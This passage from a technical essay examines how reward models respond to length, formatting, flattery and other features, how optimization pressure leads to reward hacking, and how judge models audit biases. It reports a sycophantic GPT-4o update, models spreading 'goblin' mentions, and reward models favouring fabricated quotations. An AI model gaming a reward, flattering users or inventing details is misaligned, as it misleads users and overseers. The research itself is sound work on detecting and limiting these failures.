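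In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) explicitly reject zero as the target for length's influence. They observe that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length, and they propose an adaptive correction that balances reducing length bias against preserving accuracy. If accuracy means agreement with recorded preferences, the annotators help to set the target. This improves on zero wherever annotators have good reasons to choose longer answers, but it also preserves some of any preference they have for padding.

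Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct for five features at once without retraining: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the user's wording. They find neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with a feature, and fix those neurons at their median activity whenever the model scores an answer. They ask what the reward would be if the answers were equivalent in these features, which implies that the features should have no influence. But they choose how many neurons to fix for each feature with an automated search, which tries 100 combinations and keeps the one that does best on 500 comparisons from RewardBench. The people who labelled RewardBench therefore affect how much influence each feature keeps, although nobody asked them how much it should have.

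The researchers compared their method with two others. One subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, a figure they took from earlier work. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a curve to many scored answers to estimate the part of the score that depends on length, then subtracts that part. It therefore makes large corrections to reward models with a strong preference for length and small ones to the rest. The table shows the percentage of RM-Bench comparisons that two reward models got right.

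| Correction | GRM: Easy | Normal | Hard | FsfairX: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Fitted curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Fixed neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

If style had no influence, a reward model should do about equally well in all three groups. The fitted curve comes close to this for GRM. It overcorrects for FsfairX, which becomes much better when the correct answer is the plainer one, like the newer reward models that penalise length on mathematics problems. Fixing neurons hardly changes the influence of style in either model. Shinoda and colleagues count avoiding a loss of accuracy on Easy comparisons as an advantage of their method, but a method that leaves the influence of style almost intact would avoid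 that loss too.

The choice of target also affects which correction looks best after training. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM's scores to train a version of Llama 3, then had a judge model compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The fixed penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate than fixed neurons (44.5% against 41.9%) but a lower ordinary one (40.2% against 50.1%). Someone who thinks length deserves no credit would choose the penalty, while someone who trusts the judge model's preference for longer answers would choose the neurons. The benchmark can't be used to settle this choice, because each win rate is already based on a judgment about how much length should count.

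### Human preferences as the target

Another option is to make the reward model favour a feature as often as people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues define a model's skew as the share of pairs in which it favours the version with the feature, and say this should ideally be close to the human share. They tested four reward models and three judge models on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs made by RATE's double rewriting.

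Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority, was 39.4% across all five features. For the reward models, it was over 50% on jargon and vagueness.

Reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%, so the models were wrong about the direction of the influence as well as its size. With jargon, the models scored the technical version higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. Both favoured plain language overall, but the models' penalty for jargon was too weak.

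A model can favour longer answers as often as people do and still disagree with them about which ones are better. If a model and a group of people each favoured the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews would be identical and they would disagree on 68 pairs. Something like this happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, more than halfway to the human figure, but disagreement with people fell by only 3.6 points. The models chose longer answers less often without getting much better at predicting which ones people preferred.

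The samples are also small, with 100 pairs per feature. When the researchers trained against one feature at a time, the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement ran from −17.8 to 11.0 points for length and from −5.4 to 14.9 points for lists. Both intervals include zero, so the improvement on length and the overcorrection on lists could both be due to chance.

Even a precise estimate of how often people prefer the longer response may be the wrong target, because the rate depends heavily on which pairs they see. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, annotators chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, compared with 33.7% in these edited pairs. Longer answers in ordinary data often contain more content, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for extra length and no other change. A team that took its target from ordinary data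 would therefore reward padding.

People also have preferences that designers may not want to copy. *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, reports that human evaluators and language models are both strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. Flattery is a clearer case. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people favoured the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so less often. Training against flattery reduced the models' preference for it further and raised their disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%, which the researchers describe as overcorrection. Designers who want an assistant that doesn't flatter could reasonably call the same change an improvement.

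Majority votes can also hide how little people agree. The 71.9% agreement rate on length implies that all three annotators gave the same answer on only about one pair in six. Three people tossing coins would all agree one time in four, although these annotators could also call a tie. Agreement was highest on vagueness, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and they had already described a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw.

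The human rate is still a useful starting point, particularly for features such as layout, where readers' convenience is most of what matters and designers have no strong views. A large gap between the reward model and human readers is a reason to look more closely, and a reason to change the reward model if the designers also think the readers are judging well.

### Deciding without an exact number

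This may ask too much of designers, who may have no precise view of the right size. A designer who says that lists should win 60% of the time probably couldn't explain why the figure shouldn't be 55% or 70%. She may have made up the number because somebody asked for one, as annotators do when they have no real preference. If so, calling 0.41 the endorsed size presents a guess as a measurement.

The objection is right about exact numbers, but designers rarely need them and can give a range instead. Suppose a team agrees that, between otherwise equal how-to guides, the version with more formatting should win 50% to 75% of the time. The acceptable influence then runs from 0 to 1.10 points. Skywork-V2-8B's reward for lists is well outside this range, and would be outside it even if the limit were 85%, or 1.73 points. Its reward for bold text is 1.04 ± 0.17 points, an interval that includes the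 upper limit, so the team should collect more data or leave that reward unchanged. The vagueness of the designers' views therefore affects only the verdict on bold text.

The range of win rates that designers would accept can be too wide to help. If they would accept any win rate up to 95%, the range gives them no reason to object to 2.30 points. They may still be able to name trades they would never accept. For example, a guide to replacing a light switch that doesn't tell the reader to turn off the power should not beat one that does, however well the first is laid out. Designers can agree on this without deciding how much layout is worth. They can write 200 such pairs, give the dangerous guide the better formatting, and count how often it wins. If it loses when both guides are in plain prose but wins once its steps are numbered, the influence of lists is too large for that prompt, whatever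 the win rate between two safe guides.

Such limits need to cover features in combination. Three features that add 1.10 points each would all stay within the team's range, but if their effects add up, an answer with all three would gain 3.3 points and win 96% of the time against an equally good answer with none. The combined gain could also outweigh a mistake that no single feature could. A team that sets a separate limit for each feature should also test answers that use all of them at once.

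## How the verdict depends on the strength of optimization

Designers may accept a sensitivity when a reward model ranks ordinary answers, but reject the same sensitivity when developers train a policy hard against that model. For example, a reward model that favours detail will usually pick the more useful of two drafts, but a policy trained against it for thousands of steps may fill every answer with excessive detail. Designers therefore can't judge the sensitivity without knowing how hard developers will optimize against the reward model.

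### Changed verdicts and changed consequences

Suppose a designer accepted the preference for detail and now rejects it. Her standard may be the same as before: she always thought detail was good until readers had to hunt for the answer, and she has now found that training pushes answers past that point. Or the trained policy's answers may have convinced her that she had overrated detail even in ordinary answers, in which case her verdict itself has changed.

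To find out which happened, the team can show her some ordinary answers again. If she still agrees with the reward model's ranking of them, the remedy is to optimize less or reshape the reward. If she now disagrees, the sensitivity is a fault even in a reward model that only ranks drafts. This check can mislead if she has spent a week reading bloated answers and is sick of detail, so a colleague who hasn't seen the trained policy's answers should judge the same ordinary ones.

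### A feature that helps up to a point

A small example shows how the consequences can change while everything else stays fixed. Let F be the amount of detail in an answer, and suppose that across the starting model's answers it follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The reward equals F. The true value of an answer is

V = F − F²/4 = 1 − (F − 2)²/4.

More detail improves an answer until F reaches 2 and makes it worse after that. Without selection, the average of F is 1 and the average of F² is 2, so the average true value is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.

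Now suppose that developers use best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept answer has F = 1 + Z, where Z is the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so the average true value is

1 − (E[Z²] − 2E[Z] + 1)/4.

For n = 4, E[Z] is 1.03 and E[Z²] is 1.55, which gives 0.88. For n = 64, they are 2.34 and 5.70, which gives 0.50 again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the starting model as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

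| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.83 | 0.13 |

In the table, the reward keeps rising with the number of answers per prompt, but true value peaks at about five. At 64, the developers do 64 times the work for answers that are no better on average than a random one. Designers who value detail in this way should endorse the reward for choosing among four answers and reject it for choosing among 64, even though their values are the same in both cases.

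### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which differ in how they affect whether designers would endorse a reward model's sensitivity.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected share of a higher score that reflects real quality is

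Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Optimization then raises quality less than it raises the score, but it still helps, so a designer who accepted the sensitivity as rough evidence of quality has no reason to withdraw her endorsement. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If large errors are common enough, further optimization can be harmful and not merely useless.

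In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the usual relationship between reward and true value no longer holds. The example above is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. The reward follows a straight line that approximates the curve of true value fairly well for ordinary answers. The relationship can also change abruptly, for instance if an answer becomes so long that the app cuts off its ending. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

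Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose the starting model writes more detail when it has more information to include. Selecting its most detailed answers then also tends to select informative ones. But reinforcement learning can make the policy add detail regardless of how much information it has, which breaks the link between the two. Another example is a confident tone that stops predicting correctness once developers reward it.

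Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A policy that learns to write triple spaces resembles the cobra breeders only if one thinks it has goals. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for systems that actively manipulate the reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their measurements may not apply to systems that can.

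### When the correlation breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

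In the example, the correlation between reward and true value is 0.82 among the starting model's answers. Among answers that win a best-of-64 selection, the correlation is strongly negative because all but about one in 60,000 have F above 2, where extra detail only does harm.

By this definition, best of 16 is not reward hacking, since its average true value of 0.78 is still well above the base policy's 0.50. But it is worse than best of 4, so designers should object long before the definition applies. Designers want to know when to stop optimizing, and a true value below the base policy's shows only that they would have done better not to optimize at all.

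Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation on the base policy's outputs, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved, and it penalizes large increases in an output's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. For best-of-n selection it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). In the table's units, the theorem guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.28 for best of 4, where the actual gain is 0.38, and at least 0.16 for best of 16, where the actual gain is 0.28. It does not guarantee any gain for best of 64. A designer who knew the correlation r but not the shape of the curve could therefore have approved selection among 16 answers. In practice she would have to estimate r from a sample of answers with trustworthy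 quality ratings.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty for moving away from the base policy reduced the true reward to 9.16. Training with the best setting of each penalty raised it to 16.81 for KL divergence and 16.94 for χ². These gains are modest, and the large reward model was an imperfect measure of quality, since the researchers found that a policy could hack it too under enough optimization pressure.

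### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as optimization continues. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

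d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty written with the same letter in the training objective. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both formulas, so gold scores stayed higher as optimization against them increased.

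The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With α = 0.855 and β = 0.48, the formula matches every gain in the table for the detail example to within 0.02, because average detail rises nearly in proportion to d and true value is a quadratic function of detail.

Later research has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for quality. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the starting model, relied more on simple features such as length. A correction for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so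 removing one suspect sensitivity doesn't make a reward safe to optimize without limit.

The main addition since then concerns the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward in a simplified model where response quality is normally distributed:

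gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, moving further from the starting model can improve responses. Once K exceeds the other term, extra optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses.

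To test the prediction, the researchers trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √log M, which fitted far better than M or √M, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%, so a team that quadruples its training data can justify only slightly more optimization. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

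### Why a limit on KL divergence doesn't transfer

A team that approves a sensitivity "up to a KL divergence of 2" shouldn't apply that limit to every method of optimization, because the same divergence can erase the gains under one method but not another. In the example, suppose the developers train a policy to the exact optimum of reward minus a KL penalty, with β now the strength of the penalty, instead of selecting the best of n answers. The amount of detail still follows a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean becomes 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the average true value is 0.75. At β = 0.5, the divergence is 2 and the average true value is back to 0.50, whereas best-of-n selection doesn't lose all its gains until the divergence reaches 3.17.

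Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

### The GPT-4o update

An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

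The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reasonably accepted this signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

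OpenAI's standard doesn't seem to have changed over that weekend. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company mainly applied the same standard to newly discovered consequences of its signals. The users who liked the model in the trial may have had a different standard or may not have used it for long enough. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account by OpenAI, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

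The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't claim to have optimized harder overall, but changing the balance of signals can have a similar effect. If training maximizes a weighted sum of signals minus a KL penalty, doubling the weight on users' ratings changes how those ratings affect the odds between two responses by as much as halving the weight on the KL penalty would. A signal that is safe at one weight can therefore become unsafe when developers increase its weight or weaken the signals that oppose it.

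### The goblins

OpenAI's models later developed a less harmful habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. Mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then traced the cause.

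OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs without them on the same task.

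OpenAI had endorsed a reward for playfulness without knowing that it also rewarded mentions of creatures. The designers might well have approved if they had seen only a single pair of answers, since OpenAI describes one "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. The habit became a problem because it appeared in so many answers. Testing one answer at a time would miss this, as it would with "Great question!" After tracing the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

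The habit also spread beyond the prompts on which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that some outputs containing creatures then became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, used the words even more than GPT-5.4. A team that measures optimization separately in each training run can therefore underestimate the total change. If a new model starts with habits from its predecessor's outputs, its KL divergence from its own starting point can be small even though it has moved a long way from the original model.

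### Attaching a range to an endorsement

Designers could state how much optimization each endorsement covers. For example, they might approve a preference for detail only "for choosing among up to 16 answers from this starting model, on how-to prompts". This is more honest than an unconditional verdict, and developers can test it before they train anything.

The easiest test to run is a best-of-n sweep. The team generates a large pool of answers to each prompt, scores them all, and finds which answer would win for n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. One pool is enough for every n, because the team can average over all the possible groups of n answers in the pool. People then judge the winners without knowing which n they came from, and the designers look for where quality stops improving. With 200 prompts and four values of n, the judges need to rate about 800 answers.

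The judgements have to come from something other than the reward model under test. *Whether or Where?* (2026) likewise presents its diagnostic for reward hacking in best-of-n selection as a pre-deployment audit that requires independent verification against the ground truth.

A sweep shows when the reward as a whole stops being useful, but not which sensitivity is responsible. The team can test whether it is the preference for detail by correcting the reward model for that preference and repeating the sweep. If quality keeps improving up to n = 64 instead of peaking at n = 5, the preference probably limited the range. If the peak doesn't move, the designers should look for another cause.

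A sweep can also miss failures that appear only in training. It selects among answers the starting model already writes, and in the selected answers, detail still largely goes with substance. Reinforcement learning can break that link, so developers also need to save checkpoints of the policy during training and have people judge answers from each one. A single early checkpoint isn't enough, because a policy can exploit the reward more as training continues, as happened with the weak verifier in rubric training.

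Because KL divergence transfers so poorly between methods, designers would do better to express the range in terms of what the policy writes. In the example, they could tell developers to stop when average detail passes 2, whichever method they use. Best-of-n selection would then stop at about n = 4, close to its best point, and the KL-penalized policy would stop at β = 1, exactly at its best point. The limit for the goblins could be a number of goblin mentions per thousand answers, counted across all prompts and compared with a model from before the reward existed.

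A range applies only under the conditions in which the team tested it. Changing other reward signals can invalidate earlier approval, as the GPT-4o update shows, and so can using a new starting model. Fresh data can extend the range. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k, with β as in their reinforcement-learning formula. This assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances from each round can be added together. They expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

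Sometimes designers don't need a limit. If they know detail helps only up to a point, they can replace the reward F with F − F²/4, and optimizing harder will then bring answers closer to the ideal amount of detail. A range is most useful when designers know a reward will eventually go wrong but don't know its correct shape well enough to fix it.

### Sensitivities the policy never reaches

Some sensitivities look bad in a test but never affect what users see. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which lets a proxy differ from the true reward by any amount on outputs that the base policy almost never produces.

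Best-of-n selection can multiply the frequency of any kind of answer by at most n, because an answer can win only if it is among the n that the model generates. If the starting model puts triple spaces between words in one answer per million, best of 64 will return at most 64 such answers per million, however highly the reward model scores them. Designers who use the reward model only for best-of-n selection can reject this sensitivity in principle and still reasonably decide not to spend money on removing it.

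Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Suppose triple spaces start out in one answer per million and earn a bonus as large as the 1.2-point penalty on web links. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, they would appear in about 14% of answers at the optimum. Training may never reach that optimum, because it reinforces only what the policy writes. At the starting rate, a run that generates 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing even one with triple spaces. But a different starting model might write them once in every thousand answers, and the same run would then produce about 100 examples. People who publish a reward model can't know which starting models others will use with it, so they have less reason to ignore a sensitivity just because their own policy never reached it.

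## Using language models to judge whether a sensitivity is acceptable

To apply any of the criteria so far, someone has to look at responses and decide whether a change made them better. Designers can do this for a few dozen sensitivities, but automated searches now produce thousands. Wang and colleagues tested about 320 candidate features on each of 20 topics, or 6,400 in all. Reading 20 pairs of responses per candidate, at a minute per pair, would take designers more than 2,000 hours, which is over a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore use a judge model for most of the sorting, and people see only the candidates it passes.

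### Searching for biases automatically

Wang and colleagues searched for features that a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, favours and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't. They describe their aim as finding hidden mistakes before they affect the finished AI system. They ran the search separately on each topic, such as conspiracy theories or Python debugging. Language models wrote the prompts, and six open models answered them.

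To start the search, the researchers showed a language model several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and asked which features distinguished the higher-scoring ones. They didn't mention reward-model biases, because the language model might then have listed the well-known ones. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. This nudged the language model towards features that look like faults.

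Another language model then makes counterfactual pairs by adding each candidate feature to existing answers. The reward model scores the original and the rewrite, and the judge picks the better of the two. The search drops the candidates with the smallest gains in reward or the highest win rates with the judge, generates variations of the rest, and tests again, for five rounds in total. To count as a bias, a feature must have a win rate below 50% with the judge, with ties counting as half.

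The variations can end up far from the original feature. One answer about politics contained a typo, so the language model suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. These errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. But the one after that, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91, and its variations included triple spaces.

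The surviving features then face a stricter test on new prompts. Three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) do the rewriting, because a quirk of one rewriter could otherwise look like an effect of the feature. The researchers then remove duplicates and any features that people wouldn't consider undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a last set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives the range of results across the three rewriters.

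| Feature added | Topic | Change in score | Judge's win rate for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12% to 33% |
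| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9% to 36% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11% to 55% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |
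| Brief explanations of terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| Opening that claims objectivity "as an AI" | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36% to 41% |

### Clear faults, and one the search let through

Hardly anyone would defend rewarding triple spaces, but the reward model didn't reward them on every topic. Wang and colleagues tested them on all 20 topics and found effects from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails. The average was positive on 13 topics, so designers who recorded only that triple spaces raise the reward would be wrong about the other seven.

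Invented details are a more serious fault. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation. In one example, the original answer refused to discuss a newspaper's correction, and the rewrite added that the editor, "Jane Doe", had called the story false. The researchers then wrote a broader feature by hand, giving specific but subtly false details about the fictitious event, which raised the score by 2.52 points. The feature's win rate with the judge was 15.6%, which is low enough to reject it but also shows that a capable judge sometimes accepts fabricated details.

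The definition of a bias also misses some faults, because it covers only features that the judge dislikes and not rewarded features that don't affect quality. Ending a debugging answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with each rewriter, but it didn't count as a bias because the judge's win rate was 50%. If the judge was right that the phrase doesn't affect quality, the score should not have changed under the invariance criterion.

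### Verdicts that change with the rewriter

Two of the ten findings are weaker than they look. A result had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters to count as significant, but the researchers applied this rule to the reward model and the judge separately. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model's result held with rewrites by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, and the judge's held with rewrites by GPT-5 mini and Grok, so both results held only with GPT-5 mini's rewrites.

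| Rewriter | Change in score | Judge's win rate for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +1.73 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.08 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.17 | 11% |

Only the rewrites by GPT-5 mini therefore show the reward model favouring something that the judge disfavours. The same is true of the advice about common mistakes that get people caught. For each of the other eight findings, the rewrites by at least two rewriters show both the reward model favouring the feature and the judge disfavouring it.

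The rewriters probably expressed the same feature in different ways. A response could encourage a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence by suggesting they check the claim against independent sources, which could lead them to doubt it, or by suggesting they keep a log of suspicious events, which could entrench the belief. Designers would want to treat these differently, so "encourages gathering evidence" is too vague to endorse or reject.

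The judge may also favour text from its own family of models. It was a Claude model, and its win rate was highest for Claude Haiku's rewrites on 11 of the 17 candidates and equal for all three rewriters on two more. Claude Haiku may instead have added the features more gracefully, and the study can't separate these explanations because it used only one judge. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge not to matter much as long as it was capable and aligned. They could have tested this with a second judge from another company.

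### What the judge's dislike shows

A feature can have a low win rate because it is bad wherever it appears, because it doesn't suit these prompts, because the rewriter added it clumsily, or because the judge's preferences differ from the designers'.

As the Tupac example showed, suggesting a mental health professional helps some users and not others. Designers could repeat the comparison on prompts in which the user is clearly distressed, to find out whether the judge rates the sentence poorly in general or only on prompts like the original ones. If the win rate rises well above 50%, the original verdict depended on context, and the designers should object to the reward only on prompts without signs of distress.

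Bracketed explanations probably did badly partly because the rewrites were clumsy. One rewrite explained "waveforms" as "amplitude over time", which won't help anyone who needed the explanation. Another added three explanations to an answer that the user had asked to be short. The judge was right to choose the originals, but those choices are weak evidence against explaining technical terms, which many style guides recommend. Designers could have people write a few good explanations and see whether the judge still rejects them.

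Taste is a more likely explanation for the judge's verdict on the opening that claims objectivity. The judge preferred answers without it only about 60% of the time. Some companies want their assistants to say they are politically neutral, while others find such statements irritating or untrue. If judges from other companies preferred the opening, designers would have little reason to accept this judge's verdict.

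### Comparing responses or predicting a ruling

Designers can ask a judge model either which of two responses is better or whether the designers would accept a feature's influence on the score. Wang and colleagues ask the first question and use the answer to decide whether the influence is acceptable, but the two questions can have different answers.

Ending with "Hope this helps!" doesn't make an individual answer better or worse, yet few designers would accept a reward model that adds 0.9 points for it. If the starting model ended one debugging answer in 1,000 with the phrase, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would end about nine in ten with it. Conversely, a judge may slightly prefer answers without bracketed explanations, while the designers of an assistant for beginners accept a modest reward for including the explanations because their users often don't know the terms.

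To predict a ruling, a judge needs information about what the designers want. This can come from their guidelines and rubrics, and from past rulings with reasons, which show how the designers apply general statements to particular cases. For example, if the guidelines recommend suggesting professional support "when the user shows signs of distress", a judge given them can classify a reward for that suggestion as unacceptable on ordinary questions about conspiracy theories, without treating the suggestion as bad in general.

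The judge also needs to know how large the influence is, preferably in terms of what it can outweigh. The suggestion to seek support added between 2.46 and 3.20 points. If a patient explanation of why a conspiracy theory is false added only 2 points, a bare refusal with the suggestion would score higher than a helpful explanation without it. That should trouble even a designer who likes the suggestion, but a judge can't discover it by seeing only pairs with and without the suggestion.

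The language model judge also needs the range of prompts on which the effect occurs and some answers from a policy optimized against the reward model. It should have the option to answer "can't tell", since designers who reflect on a sensitivity often need more evidence to decide.

Designers can check whether the judge uses their documents by giving it the guidelines of an imaginary company with the opposite policy. If one company wants links to official forms and the other forbids all links, the judge should reach opposite verdicts on a penalty for links. If the verdicts match, they probably reflect the judge's own preference.

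### Judging descriptions, or not judging at all

*RewardExplainer* gives the judge a description of the feature instead of a pair of responses. The method trains a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another, for example because it "restates the original equation before solving it". The method then tests each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the score rises when the behaviour is added and falls when it is removed. Training on these test results raised the pass rate from 32% to 48% for one reward model.

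The passing explanations from cases where the reward model disagreed with people then go to GPT-5.5, which combines similar ones and filters out the rest, leaving behaviours that seem unrelated to real quality. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope of the answer
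- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The last of these shows what can go wrong when a judge sees only a description of the sensitivity. In the paper's example, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is around 70%, with variation of about 2 percentage points between runs, and asks what to expect. The suspect answer gives "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to 70%. Nothing in the question supports that figure, so the answer deserves no extra credit for it. But "70%, give or take 2 points" also states uncertainty precisely, and it is a better answer than "around 70%". So a judge that reads only the description can't tell which kind of answer the reward model favours.

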